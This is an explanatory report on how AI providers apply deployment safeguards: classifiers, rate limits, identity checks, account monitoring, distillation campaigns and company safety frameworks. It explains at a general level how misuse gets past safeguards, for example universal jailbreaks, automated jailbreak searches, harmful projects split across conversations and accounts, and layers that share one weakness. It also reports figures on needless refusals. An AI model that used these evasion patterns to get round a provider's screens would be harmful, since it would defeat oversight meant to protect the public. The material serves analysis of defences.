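# Deployment safeguards for AI models and how consistently providers apply them

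## How a hosted AI model is served and where misuse can be stopped

Deployment safeguards are measures that the provider of an AI model applies while people are using the model, to prevent, detect or limit misuse. They include checks on who may open an account, caps on account usage, monitoring of accounts over time, and classifiers that detect harmful requests and answers. A classifier may be a separate model or a small detector that monitors the main model's internal activity. The provider may be the developer that trained the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a host, often a cloud company, that serves another firm's model to its own customers.

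Deployment safeguards depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Users send text over the internet and get text back, so every request passes through systems the provider controls, where the provider can stop it.

This section considers four kinds of misuse: help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale fraud, and abusive imagery such as sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes fraud and non-consensual imagery as well documented, although nobody has systematic data on how common they are. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. There is much less evidence about weapons. Several developers added safeguards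 to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a weaker finding than evidence of such help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calls the possibility "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

### From sign-up to answer

When someone signs up to use a hosted model through its API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests), the provider typically learns their email address, means of payment and network address. The provider does not yet know what they will ask the model, but it can already turn some people away, for instance by blocking connections from countries under sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that users can disguise their location and that sanctions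 lists only loosely match the actual threats.

Next the provider may ask users to prove who they are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Tying an account to a real person makes that person accountable and may deter some people from attempting misuse. But the Frontier Model Forum warns of friction, loss of privacy, stolen identities and the exclusion of legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. In July 2025 it classed identity verification as experimental or proposed, whereas every member firm's safety framework already mentioned refusal training and automated screening of prompts and answers. Providers can also use identity checks to loosen restrictions. Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers after manually vetting their legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and how well they protect their own information.

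The account then gets a quota, or rate limit, which caps requests, text or spending in a given time. Because it measures only the amount of use, not the content, it works against misuse that needs volume, such as sending thousands of scam messages, but does very little against misuse that takes few requests. Anthropic expects a would-be weapons maker without expertise to need dozens of queries spread over weeks or months, too few to reach any ordinary quota. A related but experimental measure is throttling, in which the provider detects harmful use and quietly slows or degrades the answers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a wrongly suspected researcher can then get bad answers without knowing it.

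When the user sends a prompt, a classifier can check it before the main model answers. Depending on the design, the classifier may read only the latest message, the whole conversation, or signals from inside the main model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members' practices, pairs this kind of detection with an intervention that fits the severity of what was found: blocking or altering a response, ending the session, passing the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contacting the police. Many questions about pathogens or software flaws are dangerous only if the reply is detailed, which a prompt classifier cannot check because it runs before the reply exists.

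If the prompt gets through, the main model may still refuse it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, using examples of good refusals, human ratings of answers and feedback from other AI systems. The model can use the full text of the conversation, including any instructions that the provider or customer has added. It normally has no information about the account's history or other accounts' activity unless the provider supplies some. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk.

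A classifier can then screen the answer, even while the model is still writing it, and cut the text off partway. This safeguard has the best evidence of all the real-time safeguards because it checks what the user is about to receive. It also delays every answer and requires more computation, which is one reason to keep its target narrow. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes classifiers that monitor both prompts and answers but block only "a narrow class" of information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

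After the model answers, the provider may keep a log of the exchange. Reviewers can then look at weeks of one account's requests, or at similar requests from several accounts, which real-time checks cannot do. Anthropic notes that monitoring classifiers working offline can outperform real-time ones because nobody is waiting for them to finish. Humans can read the hard cases, as authorised Microsoft employees do for flagged content on Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. After a review, the provider can close an account, inform the authorities or use the findings to help repair a classifier, but it cannot take back an answer already sent. Review also requires the provider to have kept the text, which some customers, with good reason, do not want.

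### Refusal inside the model, safeguards around it

Trained refusal is the only safeguard on this path that is part of the model itself. Training produces it by changing the model's parameters, so any copy of those parameters has the same tendency to refuse. The account checks, quotas, classifiers and logs are separate systems that the provider runs around the model, so the provider can tighten a classifier or close an account in an afternoon without changing the model.

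Neither side is enough alone. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Refusal can still improve a good deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap probably overstates the improvement somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were to be expected. It adds that these tests leave out the production classifiers and so measure only "one layer of robustness".

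Letting customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning train it further on their own data, is a case in between. This training can erode the model's refusals even though the model never leaves the provider's computers. But the provider receives the data before training begins and can screen or reject it, or compare the model's behaviour before and after training.

### Why a downloaded model loses its outer layers

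An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download. The download does not include the developer's deployment safeguards, so someone who runs a copy on their own machine needs no account and has no usage quota. No classifier monitors their use unless they install one, and the only logs are those they keep themselves.

Trained refusal comes with an open-weight model, but the user it is meant to restrain now controls the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that users can strip safeguards from open-weight models much more easily than from closed ones, and that a release is irreversible. A provider can fix a flaw in a hosted model for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Sites that distribute models can take down a dangerous one, which hinders casual users but does little about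 copies that others have already saved.

Developers of open-weight models have to do their safety work before release. They can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Developers can also attack the model themselves before releasing it. OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that the retrained models stayed below its threshold for high capability.

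Open-weight models can have deployment safeguards, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. A company that hosts one for customers can apply the same screens and account checks as it would to any other model, and several developers publish classifiers for this purpose, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. There are also ordinary reasons to run one's own copy, such as keeping medical or legal data in-house. How much it matters when safeguards are missing depends on how capable open-weight models are. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best ones were less than a year behind the best closed models.

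### Who the safeguards have to stop

A curious novice asks for something dangerous more or less directly and has little knowledge to fall back on. Trained refusal and prompt screening are the main safeguards against novices, who often give up once refused. However, a novice may be able to copy a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, without the expertise needed to find it. Anthropic regards publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat to its weapons safeguards, so it pays outsiders to report them and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

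A determined individual keeps trying after the first refusal, but each further attempt takes time and leaves a trace. Account monitoring and bans therefore matter more against this person than against the novice. OpenAI builds its biological safeguards on this idea. Someone trying to produce a known pathogen would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so the company is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer than about sustained access. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, turns the same idea into a method. Testers attack the safeguards, and the developer uses their results to estimate how much effort evasion takes. The developer then puts that estimate into a quantitative model of uplift, the help that the AI gives beyond what other tools offer, to work out how much the effort would deter people. The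 method also requires the developer to assume how fast it can respond when risk rises. The paper's worked example uses one month, which it describes as an arbitrary placeholder.

A well-resourced group, such as a criminal organisation or a state programme, can pay for skilled people, many accounts and its own hardware, so making each attempt more tedious will not deter it much. Identity checks, monitoring that links accounts, and limiting the most dangerous capabilities to verified users matter more against such a group, but verified accounts are worth stealing. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities in its cyber threat model. The reasoning about persistence is also weaker for experts, because a specialist may need one missing detail where a novice needs months of coaching. Anthropic concedes that its protection is lower where a little guidance would be enough.

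Which safeguard is most useful also depends on the kind of misuse. A fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one, so a provider can learn more from the volume and pattern of an account's activity than from screening individual texts. With abusive imagery, a single picture can do the full harm, so it matters more to screen the prompt and the output before anything reaches the user.

### Missed harm and false positives

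Every safeguard that sorts requests into harmful and harmless makes two kinds of error. It lets some harmful requests through, and it blocks some harmless ones (false positives). Engineers measure the first with recall, the share of harmful requests that the safeguard catches, and the second with precision, the share of blocked requests that were harmful. Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

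Because serious misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Consider a hypothetical million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in fifty blocked requests would be harmful. Many of the wrongly blocked users may well be biologists or security engineers, because their everyday questions most closely resemble harmful ones.

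Published results show developers moving in both directions along this trade-off. In the biology refusal tests in OpenAI's system card, the safety score on the most severe prompts rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while the score for not refusing benign prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If the scores are read as shares, unsafe answers fell from 5.7% to 0.2% and needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. These are test prompts, some from adversarial testing, so the figures are not rates for ordinary traffic. Anthropic moved the other way with the classifiers it deployed in 2025. It used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false positives than in the version that outside testers had attacked, and it acknowledged that the deployed system might be less robust than the test results implied.

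### When layers fail together

Every safeguard makes mistakes, so providers use several layers. Anthropic planned its system as four layers, each meant to catch misuse that the earlier ones missed. If layers fail independently, three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each layer's misses come from one weakness that all three share, those requests, 5% of the total, pass every layer. The combined system then misses about fifty times as many harmful requests as it would if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer on its own would not reveal the difference.

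Developers can easily give several safeguards the same weakness by accident. They may use a copy of the main model as the classifier, so that both fail on the same inputs. They may base the refusal training and the classifier on the same written definition of harm, so that any gap in the definition affects both. Or all the real-time layers may examine one conversation at a time. OpenAI points out that someone can split a harmful project into pieces that each look acceptable and spread them over several conversations, accounts and products. A third or fourth screen that also examines one conversation at a time adds very little protection against this.

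The remedy is to make the layers different from one another. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers and offline measures, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards", and has given its monitoring of high-risk cyber users more context. It is hard for outsiders to establish how well this works, because that requires testing the whole system and not only its parts. One layer can also make another less effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an outright refusal may push a malicious user to vary their approach, making the misuse harder for monitoring systems to detect.

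## 2019 to 2022: gated access, rate limits and the first content filters

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version of the model. The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could write several paragraphs of passable prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abusive posts or to impersonate others online. Because people could download GPT-2, OpenAI mainly controlled when each version came out. It released larger versions in May and August, which gave outside researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how reliably software could detect it. In November it released the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though it could not see what people did with downloaded copies. OpenAI did not fully control the timing either, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published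 their own replica of the full model in August.

From June 2020, OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 only through an API and kept the model's parameters private. Developers joined a waiting list, and OpenAI staff reviewed each proposed application before the developer could release it to the public. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries.

OpenAI hosted GPT-3, so it could now see some of the misuse. In March 2022 it wrote that it had first worried mainly about disinformation, but the cases it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Reviewing an application in advance shows what its developer intends but reveals little about what thousands of users will type. While monitoring use in 2021, OpenAI found players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, generating sexual stories about children,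 and the game's developer added a filter.

OpenAI offered GPT-3 customers an early filter that labelled text safe, sensitive or unsafe. In August 2022 it replaced the filter with a better moderation classifier, which customers could run for free on their prompts and the model's answers. The classifier returned scores for hateful, sexual and violent content and for self-harm. Customers decided whether to use it and what to do with the scores. The classifier had no category for weapons or hacking, which providers began to cover years later with classifiers they run themselves.

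### How a rate limit works

Providers have set rate limits since they first offered hosted access, and the limits still apply to almost every account. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for API customers, lists caps on requests and tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) per minute and per day, and on images per minute. Customers are stopped when they reach any one of these caps, so an account allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can reach its limit with 20 very short messages. Failed requests also count, so repeatedly resending one doesn't get around the limit.

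Anthropic enforces its caps with a token bucket, in which a "token" is a permit to send something, not a word fragment. Suppose the bucket holds at most *B* permits, each request uses one, and new permits arrive at a steady rate of *r* per second. A customer can send at most *B* + *rt* requests in any *t* seconds. With a cap of 60 requests a minute, *r* is one per second. If *B* is small, the customer has to space requests out evenly, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a short burst can trigger an error even if the minute's total is within the cap.

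Spending caps limit how much a customer can use each month. According to its guide as of September 2026, OpenAI allowed a new customer $100 of use a month and raised the limit automatically as the customer paid more. Someone who had paid $1,000 in total could use $200,000 a month. Anthropic's standard tiers, as of November 2026, capped monthly spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and new organisations could start on an evaluation tier with lower limits. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, based on past use and the standing of the account, and tells customers that no deposit or purchase moves them up. According to the 2025 version of its Gemini API guide, Google combined the two approaches, requiring customers to spend a total amount and wait for a period after payment before moving up.

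These rules differ in how much they reveal about a customer. A fraudster with a stolen card can pay $1,000 in an afternoon. Building a record of ordinary use takes longer, which gives the provider more time to notice a problem, though a patient fraudster can build one too.

All three companies cite preventing abuse and managing capacity as reasons for rate limits, but they mean different things by abuse. OpenAI lists it first among three reasons, but its example is someone deliberately overloading the API with requests, which threatens the service rather than the public. Elsewhere in the same guide, OpenAI recommends usage limits against "automated and high-volume misuse". Anthropic opens its page by saying that limits exist "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and describes its low starting limits as part of its fraud prevention. Google listed fair use, protection against abuse and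 system performance.

The published rate limits look more like capacity management than a safeguard, because they leave plenty of room for misuse. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute. For traffic above a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI's guide advises increases of no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which still allows about fivefold growth in an hour (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

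### Who shares a limit

OpenAI sets limits for each organisation and each project within it, and Anthropic sets them for each organisation. If each API key (the password that a customer's software uses) had its own limit, a customer could multiply its allowance by creating more keys. Counting by organisation prevents this, at least for customers who stay within one organisation.

The drawback is that an organisation may have a million users of its own. The provider sees them as a single customer, so a spammer among them can go unnoticed. OpenAI therefore advises customers to cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly use, to consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap, and to reserve bulk features for people they trust. Customers do not have to follow this advice, so the protection depends on whether they do.

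Websites can also limit traffic by network address, even before someone has an account. This can stop one computer from registering hundreds of accounts in an hour. But thousands of people on a university or mobile network may share one address, and commercial proxy services rent many addresses to one buyer. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's lists a per-address cap on requests to its models.

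### What volume caps slow down

Spam is the obvious target of these limits. At 400,000 output tokens a minute, a customer could generate about 1,300 emails of 300 tokens each minute, so the rate limit alone would hardly hinder a spammer. The spending cap is more restrictive. A full day at that rate would produce 576 million tokens, and even at a hypothetical price of one dollar per million, a $500 monthly cap would stop the customer after about 21 hours. A new account on a low starting tier would reach its cap much sooner.

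Rate limits can also slow an automated search for jailbreaks, in which a program tries one prompt after another. A search that needs 10,000 attempts takes almost three hours at 60 requests a minute, and two and a half minutes at 4,000. Monitoring staff or software have a chance to intervene at the lower limit but almost none at the higher one. Dividing the search among 100 accounts cuts the time to a hundredth at either limit.

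Fraud can also stay well below rate limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 real users, who believed they were talking to humans. That is roughly 117 messages a minute, while Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute. The studio also rotated through throwaway accounts supplied by resellers, so no single account had to carry all the traffic, and each message on its own looked like ordinary role-play.

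Rate limits don't prevent a model from giving a single dangerous answer. A cap low enough to block the few dozen queries a novice weapons maker would send would also block a student revising for an exam.

### Copying a model through its answers

Rate limits should work best against misuse that requires large volumes of queries, such as adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone does it covertly, usually against the teacher's terms of use. The student's developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions and trains the student on the pairs, or has the teacher grade the student's work. The most valuable material is the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which most developers hide from users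 partly to prevent this.

This combines a commercial concern with one about misuse. A rival gets the benefit of expensive research for the price of API access. The student can also acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safety measures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (February 2026). Even trained refusals carry over only if the student's developer chooses to include them. Anthropic adds that, in its own research, students gained dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. Its report gives no details of those experiments, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, so that finding needs outside confirmation.

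The Forum's brief notes that a student model's capability depends partly on how many answers its developer can obtain and on the computing power available for training. Rate limits should therefore help in principle. But the brief proposes no specific countermeasure, and Anthropic's figures show why capping each account achieves so little.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

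Dividing 16 million by 24,000 gives about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. At 4,000 requests a minute, an account could send 670 in ten seconds. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the cap on output would stretch this to less than two minutes. The spending cap is no tighter, because 24,000 accounts with $500 each add up to $12 million of use a month. (These limits are from November 2026 and may have been different during the campaigns.)

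The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic traced Moonshot's share to "hundreds" of accounts, which implies at least 3,400 exchanges each. Even 3,400 is below the limit of 4,000 requests a minute. Some attempts are small enough for one account. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, which would take one account 25 minutes at 4,000 a minute.

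Anthropic's September report covers larger campaigns and gives enough detail to work out daily rates for four of them:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), processing of copied reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
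| Moonshot, requests relayed from its own customers | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

Six requests a day is light use, and even the highest figure, 860 a day, is less than one request a minute. A programmer using a coding agent, which calls the model repeatedly as it works, can send hundreds of requests in a day, so a cap that stopped Alibaba's accounts would also stop many paying customers.

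These figures come from an accuser with a stake in the outcome. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's commerce ministry, in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rejected US claims about distillation as lacking "any actual evidence" and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), but their support is not wholly independent, since the advisory draws partly on what the companies had disclosed. Who was responsible matters a great deal for trade policy but much less for the design of rate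 limits, because whoever ran the accounts spread the traffic thinly enough to pass under any reasonable cap.

### Linking the accounts

The traffic is conspicuous only in aggregate. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts are under common control and analyze them as a group.

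That is hard because the accounts often belong to resellers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and a grey market of proxy services now supplies it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The three agencies add that distillers divide their work among developers' own APIs, cloud hosts and aggregators (services that pass requests on to many different models and may remove information about the sender). Each provider may then see only a fraction of a campaign, so linking accounts within one company is not enough to measure the whole.

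Banning accounts one at a time fails because the reseller opens more. Anthropic says it now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all together. It also runs classifiers designed to recognise extraction and can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity. Yet when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Between May and July 2026 Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for three companies. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, but the measures announced in February did not end the extraction.

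Providers can also make answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which should reduce the value of each copied exchange without limiting how many a customer can have. This may be more promising than tighter caps, because Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Halving the volume might still leave a distiller with more than enough.

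The US agencies' advisory lists rate limiting among its standard mitigations, but it also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, with shallower reasoning or changes of style, without telling the account holder, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). This resembles the quiet throttling that the Frontier Model Forum had classed as experimental, and it carries the same risk for anyone wrongly suspected. The Forum stresses in its brief that every distillation method it describes also has benign uses. A company running a large benchmark, or an enterprise customer that suddenly expands, can look much like a distiller.

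## 2023 to February 2026: company frameworks that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities

Before 2023, providers mostly added safeguards after seeing how people used their models, as OpenAI did when it found spam and racist role-play on GPT-3. Over the next two years, the leading developers promised to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, test new models for them, and release a dangerous model only with matching safeguards. Each company set out its promises in a frontier safety framework, a policy it writes for itself and can change.

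In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test models before release, share information about risks, guard model weights against theft, accept reports of flaws, help people identify AI-generated material and prioritise research on risks. The commitments did not cover what a company should do if a test revealed a dangerous ability.

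British officials addressed that gap in October 2023, shortly before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices for companies to consider, six of which matched the White House commitments. The additions included preventing and monitoring misuse, and "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, a company names a level of risk it will not accept, commits to specific safeguards for that level, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Officials wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They warned that no fixed set of tests was likely to catch every risk, and they left the practices voluntary.

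Anthropic had already published such a policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and others joined later. They pledged to define what level of risk they would find intolerable and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had kept the promise to publish. Six signatories had not, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework.

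### From a capability threshold to a release

Anthropic's 2025 policy illustrates the usual sequence. According to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model met the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran preliminary tests, and a full evaluation after either six months of fine-tuning or a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods). In the full evaluation, testers tried to get as much from the model as a realistic attacker could.

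A model past the threshold needed safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, ASL-3 required Anthropic to guard against misuse by modelling likely threats, layering its defences, attacking the safeguards to find weaknesses, fixing those quickly, monitoring use, and making arrangements for trusted users. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. If they approved, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release the model once a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model did not need stronger protection.

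A dangerous capability does not by itself block a release under such a framework. If the company can no longer argue that the model lacks the capability, it has to argue that people cannot misuse it. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, dates this change to mid-2025. Until then, companies had said that their models did not have dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, May), OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent, July) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August) then each said that their newest model might have them, and relied on safeguards instead. xAI said the same of Grok 4 in August, a month after releasing it. Stein-Perlman, who runs a scorecard of AI developers, thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind had published almost none, and he called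 xAI's claims dubious.

Companies also differ in who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse leadership's decisions. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils, but since September 2025 it has referred only to an "appropriate governance function". None of the three companies had committed to getting an outside tester's agreement that its misuse safeguards were adequate.

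### Five companies' promises on misuse

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the 2025 frameworks of four other developers, using summaries and quotations from the Future of Life Institute and Stelling and colleagues. The last column's entries for the 2025 frameworks are based on Stelling and colleagues, who found no measurable threshold for misuse safeguards in any framework.

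| Company and version | Promised safeguards against misuse | Measurable level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", controlled exemptions for trusted users, adversarial testing, rewards for reported jailbreaks, threat intelligence | Only relative to an earlier system |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Examples of "potential safeguards", with three aims: resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use, and restricting access to vetted users | None |
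| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Measures that the company "may include", designed to keep remaining risk "at acceptable levels" | None |
| Meta, July 2025 | Measures to bring risk down to "moderate levels", such as misuse filters, fine-tuning, blocking by country and staged release | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on prompts and answers, none of them tied to a capability threshold | None |

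Anthropic comes closest to setting a checkable standard. In principle, a tester could run the same attacks on the old and new versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers, and compare the results. But Anthropic does not specify which attacks count. Jailbreaking methods also improve, so a classifier exactly as robust as its predecessor may stop fewer attackers a year later.

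Stelling and colleagues give examples of measurable thresholds, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% or a refusal rate above 99%. Developers measure such things, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's refusals, but OpenAI's 2025 framework set no minimum a model had to reach. A minimum would be hard to write well because these rates depend on which prompts the testers use and how hard they try. For example, a company could meet a 99% refusal target by choosing easy prompts.

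Companies are more precise about protecting model weights from theft. Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to numbered security levels from RAND, a research organisation. Stelling and colleagues gave security measures a top score of 74%, compared with 40% for misuse safeguards. They suggest that security teams benefit from established cybersecurity practice.

Anthropic has also set itself a more specific goal outside the policy. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company committed in February 2026 to building an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would at least match all the participants in its reward programme combined. It reported success in October 2026, three months early. Outsiders could hold Anthropic to a goal like this, although the company assessed the result itself. The goal also concerns how well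 Anthropic searches for weaknesses, not how many attackers get through.

### Grading twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They derived the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Misuse safeguards fall mainly under treatment, along with security and protections from models that act against their developers' wishes.

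Each score runs from 0% (the framework does not mention the matter) to 100% (it could hardly be better), with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a reason for every score, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can dispute individual scores.

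Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. For misuse safeguards, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top score of 40%, and the others got between 10% and 30%. No company scored above 25% for showing that its misuse safeguards would meet its own threshold.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. They took the highest of the twelve scores for each criterion and averaged these with the usual weights, which gave 54%, three times the median. A combined score like this can exceed every individual company's score because companies do well on different criteria.

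This is the study's most useful result, because some company has already put each of those better commitments in writing. It is less clear whether the leading developers could carry them all out. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may be able to learn from such companies, or that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to act on them. The 54% figure may be a little high, because picking the highest of twelve partly subjective scores favours any that the graders set too generously.

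The scores measure what companies promise to do. Only tests of the deployed safeguards can establish how hard a model is to jailbreak. Stelling and colleagues excluded the safety documents that companies publish with individual models, so a developer with excellent classifiers and a vague framework would score badly. A company can also get credit for a commitment it doesn't keep. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests. The graders also checked whether a commitment was present but could not judge its quality, so a company could earn a high score for a clearly defined threshold that it had set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

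Other graders reach different rankings. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. The rankings differ because AI Lab Watch also covers areas such as safety research. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, which is a reason for some caution about that score.

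They also found that two companies had weakened their wording during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards, but its August version omitted this commitment. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) through adversarial testing and revised threat models, but from September it said only that it might do so "if deemed necessary". Neither company explained the change. They may have kept the same practices internally, but outsiders can no longer hold them to the old wording, which matters more now that laws in California and the EU refer to these frameworks.

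### Clauses that depend on rivals

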